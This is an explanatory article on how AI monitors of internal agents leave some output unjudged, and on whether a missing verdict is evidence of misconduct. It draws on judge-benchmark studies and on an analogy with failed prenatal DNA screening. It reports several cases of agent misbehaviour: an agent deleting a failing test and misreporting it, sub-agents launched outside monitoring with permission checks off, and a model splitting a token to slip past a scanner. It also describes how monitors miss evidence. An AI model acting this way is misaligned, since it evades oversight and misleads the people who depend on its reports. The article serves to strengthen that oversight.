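# What to infer when an AI monitor cannot judge part of an agent's output

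## How part of an agent's work ends up without a verdict

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. AI companies now give agents a good deal of internal work, including safety research and model training, and the agents produce far more text than any staff could read. So the companies use a second AI system, a monitor, to read the record of what the agents did. The monitor gives a verdict on each piece of the record, flagging it if it looks like misconduct and clearing it if it does not. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight that agents inside AI companies now get.

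Some of the agents' output gets no verdict because it never reaches the monitor, the monitor fails on it, or the monitor returns "cannot tell". Such output is unjudged, and the system's coverage is the share of output that did receive a verdict. An overseer with 96% coverage and a handful of confirmed cases still has to decide what to believe about the other 4%, and what to do about it. The same problem arises when people skip the income question on a survey, or when a laboratory receives samples too dilute to read.

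### From an action to a verdict

An agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the software around the model runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The transcript records what the agent saw, wrote and did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for runs that can last hours, days or weeks. Most monitors can't take in a transcript that long at once, so it generally has to be sent in pieces, called segments.

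Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent was asked to update a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it and noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the integration tests as converted.

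The monitor receives the segment that holds the deletion and the summary, together with a rubric. In Zhang's study, the rubric contained a definition of the behaviour, a procedure for deciding whether it was present, and worked examples. The monitor writes an answer, and a program extracts the verdict and stores it. If the verdict is "flagged", the segment moves on towards a person, who examines it, judges whether it is really a concern and decides how to respond, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains.

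An agent's output usually passes through more than one automated step before it reaches a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, beginning with probes that read the model's internal activations, followed by AI reviewers and investigators. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that a second-stage filter at the developer Anthropic removes false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers for reading.

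Most of this monitoring happens offline, after the agent has acted. If the agent deleted a test, for example, the test is already gone when a reviewer opens that segment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this "asynchronous monitoring" separately from "blocking interventions", which can stop an action before it takes effect.

### Work that never reaches the monitor

The simplest reason for a missing verdict is that nobody recorded the work. The blogger retells a case from Anthropic. An employee whose AI use left no log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and those ran outside the monitoring too. One of them deleted many jobs, which people discovered because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs,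 but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

A log can also be empty because recording was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) concerns filters on people's conversations rather than a monitor of agents, but the same failure can happen with either. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological-weapons misuse blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors converse with its models, because a single setting had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. The lack of flags during those eleven months therefore gave no information about the conversations.

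In that case the raw transcripts survived, which made a late verdict possible. Anthropic ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, where people deliberately attack a system to test it. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody can do the same for the agent that deleted the jobs, because there is no record of the actions in question.

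More commonly, the record exists but the system doesn't send it to the monitor, because companies check only a sample. According to the blogger, Anthropic's internal sampling rates in mid-2026 ranged from 100% for one type of agent traffic to 0.02% for the traffic not covered by other categories. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) has since described changes to the company's monitoring. Random sampling at least selects segments regardless of their content. Other selection methods don't guarantee this, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

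Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed some of the transcripts it should have covered. The company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to do the searching to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that they contained a fourth incident. Readers of the original figures could not have known that the search had missed anything. This single case is little evidence of how often such gaps hide incidents.

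Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass picked out. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Whether the other 472 million or so transcripts got a verdict depends on which question the verdict answers.

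These outputs did get a verdict on whether Claude had broken into a real system over the internet. A program looked for signs of a connection and found none, which amounts to being cleared by a crude test. They remain unjudged for other kinds of misbehavior.

### Segments that reach the monitor and get no answer

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If a segment is too long, either the request fails or the software trims the text to fit. Trimming is the worse problem because the monitor may well return a verdict on what is left. Suppose the software had trimmed the part of Zhang's transcript that contained the test's deletion. The rest would show passing tests and a tidy summary, and a monitor could reasonably clear it. The log would then show a verdict for the whole segment, even though the monitor never saw the deletion.

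Some monitors lack context by design. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that one of Anthropic's two offline monitors reads only completions, so it gets what the agent wrote without the preceding prompt. Whether an agent was wrong to delete a test depends partly on whether the user asked for that, and this information may be only in the prompt.

A verdict can also be missing because the monitoring process broke down. The server may time out. The monitor, which is itself a language model with safety training, may refuse to discuss a transcript full of attack code. Or it may write three paragraphs instead of the one-word answer the program is built to read, so the program cannot extract a verdict.

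A line of code that nobody thought hard about may hide missing verdicts. If the program stores "flagged" when it finds that word in the monitor's reply and "not flagged" otherwise, it records every time-out and refusal as "not flagged", and nobody can later count the segments that went unjudged.

Finally, the monitor may read the whole segment, work as intended, and answer that it cannot tell, but only if its designers allowed that answer. Zhang had the judge (an AI model that grades text) give a yes or no on every transcript, including those it marked as a "tough call". If another team also let the same judge answer "cannot tell", the team would report lower coverage on the same transcripts, probably with fewer wrong verdicts. Coverage figures from two systems are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each handled uncertain cases.

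### A wrong "cleared" is a different fault

A monitor that reads a segment of misconduct and clears it has returned a wrong verdict. OpenAI describes an example in which its long-running model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and put them back together only when the program ran, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. A scanner that passes such a program has read all of it but judged it incorrectly.

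Missing verdicts and false "cleared" verdicts have to be found in different ways. A well-kept log shows which segments have no verdict, so anyone can count them. A false "cleared" looks exactly like a true one, so to find it testers need transcripts whose true status they already know, a better monitor, or luck. The same goes for a flag that a later filter wrongly discards, because the segment had a verdict and the system overturned it. GovAI raises this possibility about Anthropic's pipeline.

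monika_j and Hobbhahn draw a related line when they set out what a developer should be able to show about its monitoring. They separate the claim that monitors are in place across all internal uses of agents from the claim that those monitors would detect a rogue deployment. A time-out fits neither claim neatly. The monitor was in place, and it did not overlook anything, because it never answered.

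### A week of 10,000 segments

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 segments in a week. This total comes from a count independent of the monitor, such as the usage meter on the model's servers, so it includes segments that nobody logged or sent to the monitor. The monitor returns a verdict on 9,600, and human reviewers confirm 24 of those as misconduct. The other 400 segments are unjudged, for any mix of the reasons above.

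For simplicity, we assume that the verdicts on judged segments are correct, so 24 are misconduct and 9,576 are not. No real monitor is that accurate, but the assumption makes the uncertainty easier to study by confining it to the 400 unjudged segments.

Misconduct then makes up 0.25% of the judged segments, or one in 400. By comparison, Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of sessions from Transluce's own traffic. The comparison is loose because a session is usually longer than a segment, but the invented figure is not outlandish.

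There are three simple policies for the 400, and a company that never chooses one will probably end up following one anyway.

- Ignore them. The company reports 24 cases in 9,600 segments, or 0.25%, which is right only if whatever prevented the verdicts had nothing to do with misconduct.
- Treat them as cleared. The company reports 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%, and so counts a failure to look as a finding of innocence.
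- Treat them as flagged. The company now has 424 flags, many of which may be nothing worse than a time-out, and reviewers who can read 50 a week would need eight weeks for the extra 400.

The first two policies have the same practical effect, because under both of them nobody opens any of the 400 segments. Their figures differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If 30 of those segments contained misconduct, the company would have missed more cases that week than it caught.

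## How often AI judges return no verdict, and on which inputs

The 400 unjudged segments in the invented week are 4% of the total. Researchers have found rates of missing verdicts from zero to over 40%, depending on the judge model and what it read. These rates come from benchmarks, where every item reaches the judge, so they leave out work that nobody logged or sent to the judge.

### Refusals on a harmless medical task

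*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when its instruction is reworded. The study ran 25 judges on 880 items across four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from one to five, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. Each item was presented with two wordings of the instruction, both calling for the same decision.

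They also distinguished two kinds of failed reply. A refusal is a reply that the model's provider marks as declined, usually with no text. A malformed reply has text, but the program reading it can't turn it into one of the permitted answers. Providers mark refusals differently, so code that recognises only one provider's marking would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

The refusals occurred on the relevance task, which used passages about COVID-19. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, declined none, and neither did any of the 22 judges from other developers.

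Sonnet's 1,000 calls on this task (500 prompts, two wordings each) produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the refusal rate as 24.7%, slightly less than the 24.9% these counts imply. Either way, coverage was about 58%. A team that logged both kinds of failure as formatting errors would see a 41.7% error rate and might rewrite the output instructions, which would do nothing about the refusals.

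The subject matter seems to cause the refusals. Sonnet refused nothing on the other three tasks, and one of those, choosing the better response, has the same A-or-B format. That comparison is weak because Sonnet was given only 44 of that task's prompts before the researchers' credit ran out. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the judge's safety behaviour. Passages about a virus may well resemble the text a filter against biological weapons is meant to catch, even when the judge only has to choose which passage better fits a search query.

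The paper concludes that the missing verdicts are not missing at random, because judges are most likely to return no verdict on sensitive topics. Statisticians usually use that phrase for a narrower case, in which the chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself, here the verdict that the judge would have given. The refusal counts show that gaps depend on the judge and probably on the subject, both of which an overseer can record, but they don't establish that gaps depend on the missing verdict.

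A second difficulty is that rewording an instruction can change whether the judge answers at all, so a refusal is one of the effects under study. Computing agreement only on pairs of prompts without a refusal would select cases by an outcome of the experiment, so the researchers add worst-case bounds. Of the 500 pairs, 130 contained a refusal. Sonnet's rate of agreement with itself is 0.486 if all 130 are counted as disagreements and 0.746 if all are counted as agreements.

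Sonnet's refusals seem to have depended mostly on the item, not its wording. The 249 refusals fell in 130 pairs, so Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one wording in the other 11.

Because other judges answered the items that Sonnet refused, the researchers could check whether those items were unusual. They recomputed the three Claude models' scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. No score changed by more than 0.008, so the refused items were apparently about as sensitive to rewording as the rest. They might still differ in other ways, and a company with a single monitor couldn't run this check.

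### Verdicts that a program throws away

Malformed replies were more widespread than refusals, but they were also concentrated in certain tasks. The table gives the percentage of malformed replies for some of the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested.

| Judge | True or false | Coherence, 1 to 5 | More relevant passage | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 43.2 (44 prompts) |
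| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Sonnet's 22.4% on the relevance task excludes refused calls from the denominator. The Gemini and Qwen3 rows suggest that newer or larger models in a family often do better. However, Qwen3.8-27B fails on true-or-false questions that the much smaller Qwen3-8B nearly always answers in the right form. A company can't assume that a monitor with full coverage on one kind of segment will also have it on another.

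Sonnet's malformed rate on the relevance task depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It was 32.7% in one set of wordings and 12.2% in the other. Some instructions said "Answer A or B only" and others left out "only". Bellibatlu and colleagues had noted beforehand that two of the five instructions did not insist on a one-word reply.

The coherence column is nearly all zeros, but rewording changed more verdicts on coherence than on any other task, and only six of the 25 judges reached the researchers' modest accuracy threshold. A judge asked for a digit between one and five will nearly always produce one, so high coverage on such a task is little evidence that the verdicts are good.

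Some replies that the program counted as malformed were answers. Five judges wrote "UNCLEAR" on coherence items, and Sonnet did so four times on true-or-false questions, although the instructions didn't offer that option. A monitor's "cannot tell" could likewise be counted as an error and go unnoticed.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding output format and had a larger share of verdicts missing. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged one another's feedback. For each comment, the judge had to return a structured record that repeated the comment and its line number, gave a short analysis, and labelled the comment "valid" or "invalid". Of about 193,000 comments to be labelled, some 18,000 came back without a usable label, a share the researchers give as 9.7%.

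Many of these failures were trivial. In some, the judge paraphrased the comment, so the program couldn't match it to the original. In others, the judge wrote "line 3" where the program expected "3", or invented a label such as "partially valid". Larger models, such as Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4.1, had fewer missing verdicts than smaller ones, such as GPT-4o mini. These models are now old, so the 9.7% figure is a poor guide to current ones.

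Jain and colleagues wrote a repair program that accepted near-matches in the text, tolerated irregular line numbers and converted nonstandard labels to standard ones. It cut the share of missing labels from 9.7% to 3.5%, so nearly two thirds of the missing verdicts were recoverable from the judges' replies. A company that keeps its monitor's raw replies can make the same repair at almost no cost. The recovered verdicts are only as accurate as the judge, though, and these judges typically recognised fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments.

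A missing verdict in a batch can also cause later verdicts to be matched to the wrong items. In a side experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to Haiku fifty at a time, and one batch came back eight answers short. They rejected it and ran it again because every answer after the gap would have been assigned to the wrong item. A company that batches segments to save money runs the same risk, and counting the verdicts in each batch is enough to catch it.

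### What researchers do with the gaps

How a study handles missing verdicts can affect its result more than how many are missing. Jain and colleagues used the judges' labels to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human labels for six of the models. Under a simple majority rule, a comment counted as valid if at least eight of the 14 judges said so and invalid otherwise, so a missing vote counted against it. The worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points before the repair and 4.8 after it.

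They also tried a veto rule, under which a comment was invalid if at least four judges called it invalid, so a missing vote now counted in the comment's favour. Missing votes barely affected this rule, and its worst error after the repair was 2.8 points.

Leaning towards "valid" was usually right because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, but that doesn't justify treating a missing verdict as a good sign in a monitoring system. Nearly all of a company's segments are free of misconduct too, so a system that clears whatever it can't judge will look accurate on average, however much misconduct it misses.

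*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes task pairs with a missing result from its scores. It tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other contains a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should make the agent decline or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, and the best of 17 models did so on 59.5% of pairs. The denominators exclude any pair in which either run ended without a result because the connection failed, the agent used up its allowed turns, or the model refused on policy grounds.

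Dropping those pairs assumes that the agent would have done about as well on them as on the rest. That is reasonable for a failed connection, but less so for the other two causes, because the benchmark measures restraint. An agent that runs out of turns on a flawed task may not have known when to stop, and a policy refusal on a sound task looks like the excessive caution that the paired design is meant to detect.

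The number of lost runs was probably small. Liu and colleagues report that in 115 of the flawed-task runs, or 2.6%, the agent took the harmful action and then said that it had declined. Allowing for rounding, that implies a total of roughly 4,340 to 4,510 runs. There would have been 4,471 if none were lost, so at most about 3% were. Losing 3% could change the order of models as close as the top two, which scored 59.5% and 59.4%, but it would not change the main finding. Most of the lost runs could still belong to one or two models.

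The company with 400 unjudged segments could ignore the gaps, count them as good, or count them as bad, and each policy has a counterpart in published research. Bellibatlu and colleagues use two of them at once. They remove refusals and count malformed replies as disagreement, on the grounds that a judge that wrote something had made a judgement, even if no program could read it.

### Evidence the monitor never saw

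A careful log would show all of the gaps described so far. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many gaps such a log would miss. They built a benchmark of software projects and coding sessions in which a monitor has to find decisions that a user would want to check. In one part, they made five changes to each project's code that contradicted its documentation but still passed the existing tests. In another, they removed requirements from the documentation, and the monitor had to notice what the code did without instruction. A third part used real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done.

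For three monitors, they then traced each failure to the first step that went wrong. The monitor might never have opened the right file. It might have opened the file, but the program that chose which parts to display left out the relevant lines. Or it might have been shown the lines and misjudged them.

The model GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 changes. In seven cases it hadn't opened the file, in 27 the extract left out the relevant lines, and in 77 it had the evidence but got it wrong. Across the three monitors and the benchmark's two code-based parts, the evidence never reached the monitor in 19% to 31% of failures, which is 7% to 15% of everything there was to find.

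A log of missing verdicts would omit these cases, as it would the trimmed segment in the previous section, although here the monitor selected some of what it read. The remedy is to record, with each verdict, which files and lines the monitor received.

In every failure that Sun and colleagues examined on the real sessions, the monitor had received the relevant events, so all of those failures were misjudgements. Monitors seem to do worse on longer sessions. When three monitors read the raw sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third and 42.2% of the longest third. The two parts built on code also showed a decline with length, though it was fairly mild in one of them.

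This is evidence that long inputs make verdicts worse, not that they make missing verdicts more common. It's also weaker than it looks because Sun and colleagues compared different sessions, and long ones may contain subtler decisions as well as more text. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is short for agents that now work for days. A better test would pad one session that has a known problem with innocent activity, and separately count wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and requests that fail because the text is too long.

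A monitor can also return a verdict on every input and still give an overseer almost no information. Sun and colleagues asked monitors for a yes or no on 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the raw sessions, gave a verdict on all 100, but it answered yes for 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so a yes hardly helped to tell the groups apart.

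### Whether misconduct is commoner among the unjudged

None of these studies measured this, and most couldn't have. A choice between two passages about COVID-19 contains no misconduct to find, and Sun and colleagues simply marked a monitor wrong when it overlooked a decision.

Jain and colleagues came closest to answering this question. People had labelled all of the feedback from six of the models, so someone could use those labels to compare how often the judges failed to label valid and invalid comments. The published results break down the missing labels by judge, which doesn't allow that comparison. Even a higher rate for invalid comments would be only a hint about agents, since bad programming advice is very different from misconduct that an agent might want to hide.

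To learn whether a monitor returns no verdict more often on misconduct than on innocent work, testers would need transcripts of both kinds, correctly labeled in advance and matched for length and subject. They would run the transcripts through the whole pipeline and count how often each group came back without a verdict. Matching by subject is important because a monitor that returns no verdict on virology may also return none on attack code, which appears in legitimate security work as well as in break-ins. Without matching, a difference between the groups might reflect only their subjects.

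## When a missing verdict changes the odds of misconduct

A missing verdict is evidence of misconduct if the monitor leaves misconduct unjudged more often than innocent work. The strength of that evidence depends on the two rates. If they are equal, a missing verdict does not change the odds of misconduct.

### The rule for updating

Let M stand for misconduct and U for unjudged, so that P(U | M) is the probability that a segment gets no verdict given that it contains misconduct. The probability that a segment contains misconduct and also goes unjudged is P(M) × P(U | M). The probability that it is innocent and goes unjudged is P(not M) × P(U | not M). Dividing the former by the latter gives the odds of misconduct among unjudged segments:

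P(M | U) / P(not M | U) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(U | M) / P(U | not M)]

This is Bayes' theorem written in odds. On the right, the first bracket holds the prior odds, which are the odds of misconduct before we know the verdict is missing. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a missing verdict when there is misconduct divided by the probability when there is none. Their product is the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

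Even a high ratio doesn't make misconduct likely if misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million segments contain misconduct, so the prior is 1 in 10,000, and the monitor returns no verdict on 4% of innocent segments and 40% of guilty ones, a ratio of 10. The unjudged segments then include 39,996 innocent ones and 40 guilty ones, so the chance that any one of them contains misconduct is about 1 in 1,000. An overseer who treated every missing verdict as proof of guilt would nearly always be wrong. But the unjudged segments are 4% of the output and contain 40% of the misconduct, so reviewing them would find misconduct about ten times as often as reviewing a random sample of the same size.

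The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the rate at which innocent segments go unjudged, because P(U | M) can't exceed 1. So if a monitor often fails on harmless material, its failures can never be strong evidence of misconduct. If 4% of innocent segments go unjudged, the ratio is at most 25. If a monitor failed on innocent work as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the COVID-19 passages, the ratio would be at most 2.4.

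### A blood test whose failures carry information

Doctors have to make this inference in prenatal screening, where researchers have measured the ratio. A pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA, mostly her own and some from the placenta. Laboratories check these fragments for a trisomy, an extra copy of a chromosome. Trisomy 21 causes Down syndrome, and trisomies 18 and 13 are rarer and more severe.

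The signal is faint. Genovese, Mello and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chromosomal phase improves aneuploidy detection in non-invasive prenatal testing* that chromosome 21 normally supplies about 1.0% of the DNA fragments. If a tenth of the DNA comes from a fetus with trisomy 21, that share rises only to 1.05%. If 3% of the DNA is fetal, it rises only to 1.015%, which is hard to tell from chance. Most laboratories therefore set a minimum fetal share and return no result below it.

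Norton, MacPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Obstetrical, perinatal, and genetic outcomes associated with nonreportable prenatal cell-free DNA screening*, analysed 17,851 pregnancies from the SMART study. In every pregnancy, a genetic test of the fetus or newborn showed the true result, whether or not the screening test had worked. Overseers of AI agents rarely have a comparable way to check every output, including those the monitor could not judge.

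The first blood sample gave no result in 602 pregnancies, or 3.4%. Ten of these (1.7%) had one of the three trisomies, against 123 of the 17,249 with a result (0.7%). The test failed in 10 of the 133 pregnancies with a trisomy (7.5%) and in 592 of the 17,718 without one (3.3%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

Norton and colleagues also give an odds ratio comparing failed tests with successful ones. Adjusted for the mother's age and the stage of pregnancy, it is 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4) in the paper's abstract and 2.1 (1.1 to 4.0) in its results section. With only ten trisomies among the failures, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fourfold increase in the odds.

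Revello, Sarno and colleagues (2016), in *Screening for trisomies by cell-free DNA testing of maternal blood*, reported the same kinds of counts for 10,698 pregnancies in England. The table compares the two studies. Each ratio is the failure rate in pregnancies with that trisomy divided by the failure rate in pregnancies with none of the three.

| Fetus | No result, among 17,851 pregnancies | Ratio | No result, among 10,698 pregnancies | Ratio |
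|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 592 of 17,718 (3.3%) | | 308 of 10,472 (2.9%) | |
| Trisomy 21 | 3 of 100 (3.0%) | 0.9 | 3 of 160 (1.9%) | 0.6 |
| Trisomy 18 | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | 3.3 | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | 2.7 |
| Trisomy 13 | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 10.0 | 1 of 16 (6.3%) | 2.1 |
| Any of the three | 10 of 133 (7.5%) | 2.3 | 8 of 226 (3.5%) | 1.2 |

The counts for trisomies 18 and 13 are tiny, but there is a biological reason to believe the pattern. The fetal DNA comes from the placenta, which tends to be small in trisomies 18 and 13 and about normal in trisomy 21 (Down syndrome). Revello and colleagues found a median fetal share of 11.0% in unaffected pregnancies, 10.7% in trisomy 21, 8.6% in trisomy 18 and 7.0% in trisomy 13. A systematic review by Palomaki and Kloza (2018), *Prenatal cell-free DNA screening test failures*, found an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.62 to 1.55) for trisomy 21, so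 a failed test seems to be no evidence for or against it.

Trisomy 13 also shows that a rare condition can remain unlikely even after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. In the larger study, a failed test raised the probability of trisomy 13 from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 120, and 597 of the 602 pregnancies with a failed test did not have it.

The combined ratio of 2.3 is an average over three conditions, so it would change if their proportions changed. "Misconduct" probably covers cases that are at least as varied. An agent that deletes a failing test leaves an ordinary transcript, while one that starts sub-agents outside the logging system leaves none, so a single ratio would not be accurate for either.

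Most failed tests have innocent causes. A heavier woman has more of her own DNA in her blood, which dilutes the fetal DNA. In *Maternal Characteristics, First-Trimester Biomarkers and Cell-Free DNA Fetal Fraction* (2026), the fetal share of the DNA was below 4% in 9 of 53 women with a body mass index of 30 or more (17.0%) and in 11 of 449 other women (2.4%). *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies* (Madrigal Bajo, Jodar Bifet and Badenas Orquin, 2025) reports that the mother's autoimmune disease can have a similar effect. Laboratory processing problems caused 31% of the failures in the English study.

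### Why the published figures differ so much

Other studies report far larger effects. *Implications of failure to achieve a result* (Chan, Smet and colleagues, 2018) reports chromosomal abnormalities in 6.5% of women whose test had failed at a private practice in Sydney, against 0.2% in the comparison group. The first rate is more than 30 times the second, but it is based on about eight affected pregnancies.

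That figure compares women with failed tests to the general Australian obstetric population. The women with failed tests were older and heavier, and older women have more trisomies whether or not a test fails. The factor of 30 therefore reflects both the failed tests and the kind of patient who attends that practice. Madrigal Bajo and colleagues repeat the two percentages in their review but call the comparison group only "controls", which hides the difference between the groups.

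*Cytogenetic outcomes following a failed cell-free DNA screen* (Bellai-Dussault, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports a relative risk of 130 for the three trisomies, from 35,146 pregnancies in Ontario. That figure compares failed tests with low-risk results, and the test had already removed nearly all the trisomies from the low-risk group. If a test detects 99% of trisomies, the low-risk group has only about a hundredth of the usual rate, so failed tests would show a relative risk of about 100 even if failure were unrelated to trisomy. The reported 130, with an interval from 65 to 263, is therefore little evidence that failure itself matters.

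An overseer could easily make the same mistake by comparing unjudged segments with cleared ones. In the invented week of 10,000 segments, cleared segments contain no misconduct, so a single segment with misconduct among the 400 unjudged would make the relative risk infinite, even if time-outs occurred at random. The right comparison is with all segments, or with all judged segments, including the flagged ones.

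The Ontario study's absolute figure is easier to interpret. Pregnancies with failed tests had 5.4 more trisomies per 100 than those with low-risk results. That is a high rate, but many of the women with failed tests were at high risk before the test. According to BORN Ontario's *Infographic on cell free DNA*, the province pays for the test if a woman meets certain criteria, such as a positive result on an earlier screen.

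Laboratories also differ in the fetal share below which they return no result. According to Genovese and colleagues, tests that count fragments usually need a fetal share of 3.5% to 4%, while a commercial test that compares genetic variants can return results down to 2.8%. *Clinical experience across the fetal‐fraction spectrum of a non‐invasive prenatal screening approach* (Hancock, Ben‐Shachar and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that gave a result for 99.9% of 58,105 pregnancies. In the SMART study, an updated algorithm cut the failure rate from 3.4% to 1.4%. A likelihood ratio therefore applies only to the version of the test it was measured on. A company that replaces its monitor's underlying model or changes the maximum segment length needs to measure the ratio again.

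### What doctors offer after a failed test

Professional societies in the United States recommend offering women with a failed test genetic counselling and further evaluation, including a diagnostic test, and Norton and colleagues agree. In a diagnostic test, a doctor samples the placenta or the fluid around the fetus, which Madrigal Bajo and colleagues say carries a 0.1% to 0.2% risk of miscarriage. A trisomy risk of 1.7% is low but roughly ten times the risk of the procedure, so offering the test can be reasonable even though most failed tests have a harmless explanation.

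Revello and colleagues would make more use of the prior. They think the decision should depend on the woman's earlier screening result and a detailed ultrasound scan. All eight trisomies among their failed tests already had an estimated risk of at least 1 in 13 from earlier screening. A likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 370, and a risk of 1 in 13 to about 1 in 5, so the same failed test can justify different advice. (Doctors can also simply repeat the blood test.)

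With an AI monitor, the overseer's existing knowledge about the segment, such as the agent's permissions and any flags on neighbouring segments, plays the role of earlier screening. A missing verdict on the output of an agent with access to a company's security keys deserves more attention than one on the output of an agent that formats spreadsheets, even if it changes the odds of misconduct by the same factor in both cases.

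### Splitting the ratio by cause

If a log records why each verdict is missing, an overseer can use a different likelihood ratio for each cause. Consider 400 unjudged segments, 300 of which failed in a server outage (ratio 1) and 100 of which the monitor refused to read (ratio 10). With a prior of 1 in 400 for each segment, the outage segments should contain about 0.75 cases of misconduct and the refusals about 2.4. Reviewers with time for 50 segments would expect to find 1.2 cases if they read only refusals and 0.4 if they picked at random from all 400. An overseer who applied a single pooled ratio of about 3.2 to every segment would have no reason to review the refusals first.

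Norton and colleagues split their failed tests in this way. Trisomies made up 2.1% of failures with a low share of fetal DNA, 1.0% of those with enough fetal DNA but an uninterpretable pattern, and 1.9% of those where the share was not measured. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In *Fetal fraction-based risk algorithm for non-invasive prenatal testing*, McKanna, Ryan and colleagues (2019) used data from more than 165,000 pregnancies to estimate the expected fetal share at a given maternal weight and stage of pregnancy, for normal pregnancies and for each of several abnormalities. They could then check whether a particular woman's low share was surprising. The model gave some women a raised risk and the rest a risk no higher than their age and stage of pregnancy already implied.

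Genovese and colleagues describe a patient whose laboratory used this kind of reasoning. She was 35, weighed 145 pounds and was 11 weeks pregnant, and her fetal share was 3.4%. The test was inconclusive, but the laboratory still reported a 5.7% risk of trisomy 18, trisomy 13 or an entire extra set of chromosomes, because a share that low was unusual for someone of her weight at that stage. The fetus had trisomy 18. One case can't show that such risk figures are accurate, but it does show that an inconclusive test can still provide information.

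The ratio can be very large if the condition itself spoils the measurement. In *Fetal Y chromosome abnormalities cause false-low fetal fraction in NIPT* (2026), 8 of 70 pregnancies with a low measured share of fetal DNA had a sex-chromosome abnormality, compared with 50 of 24,020 others. The adjusted odds ratio was 78. All eight had a damaged or partly missing Y chromosome. Laboratories often estimate the fetal share in male pregnancies from Y-chromosome DNA, so damage there can make the share look lower than it is. The equivalent for an agent would be switching off the logging, which is misconduct that also creates the gap in the record.

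### Adjusting for length and other innocent causes

Segment length alone can make missing verdicts more common in segments with misconduct. Longer segments give an agent more chances to misbehave, and the monitor may also fail on them more often. Suppose that 150 of 20,000 long segments contain misconduct, as do 100 of 80,000 short ones. The monitor fails on 12% of long segments and 2% of short ones, whether or not they contain misconduct. It then returns no verdict on 20 of the 250 segments with misconduct (8%) and 3,980 of the 99,750 without it (4%), a ratio of 2.

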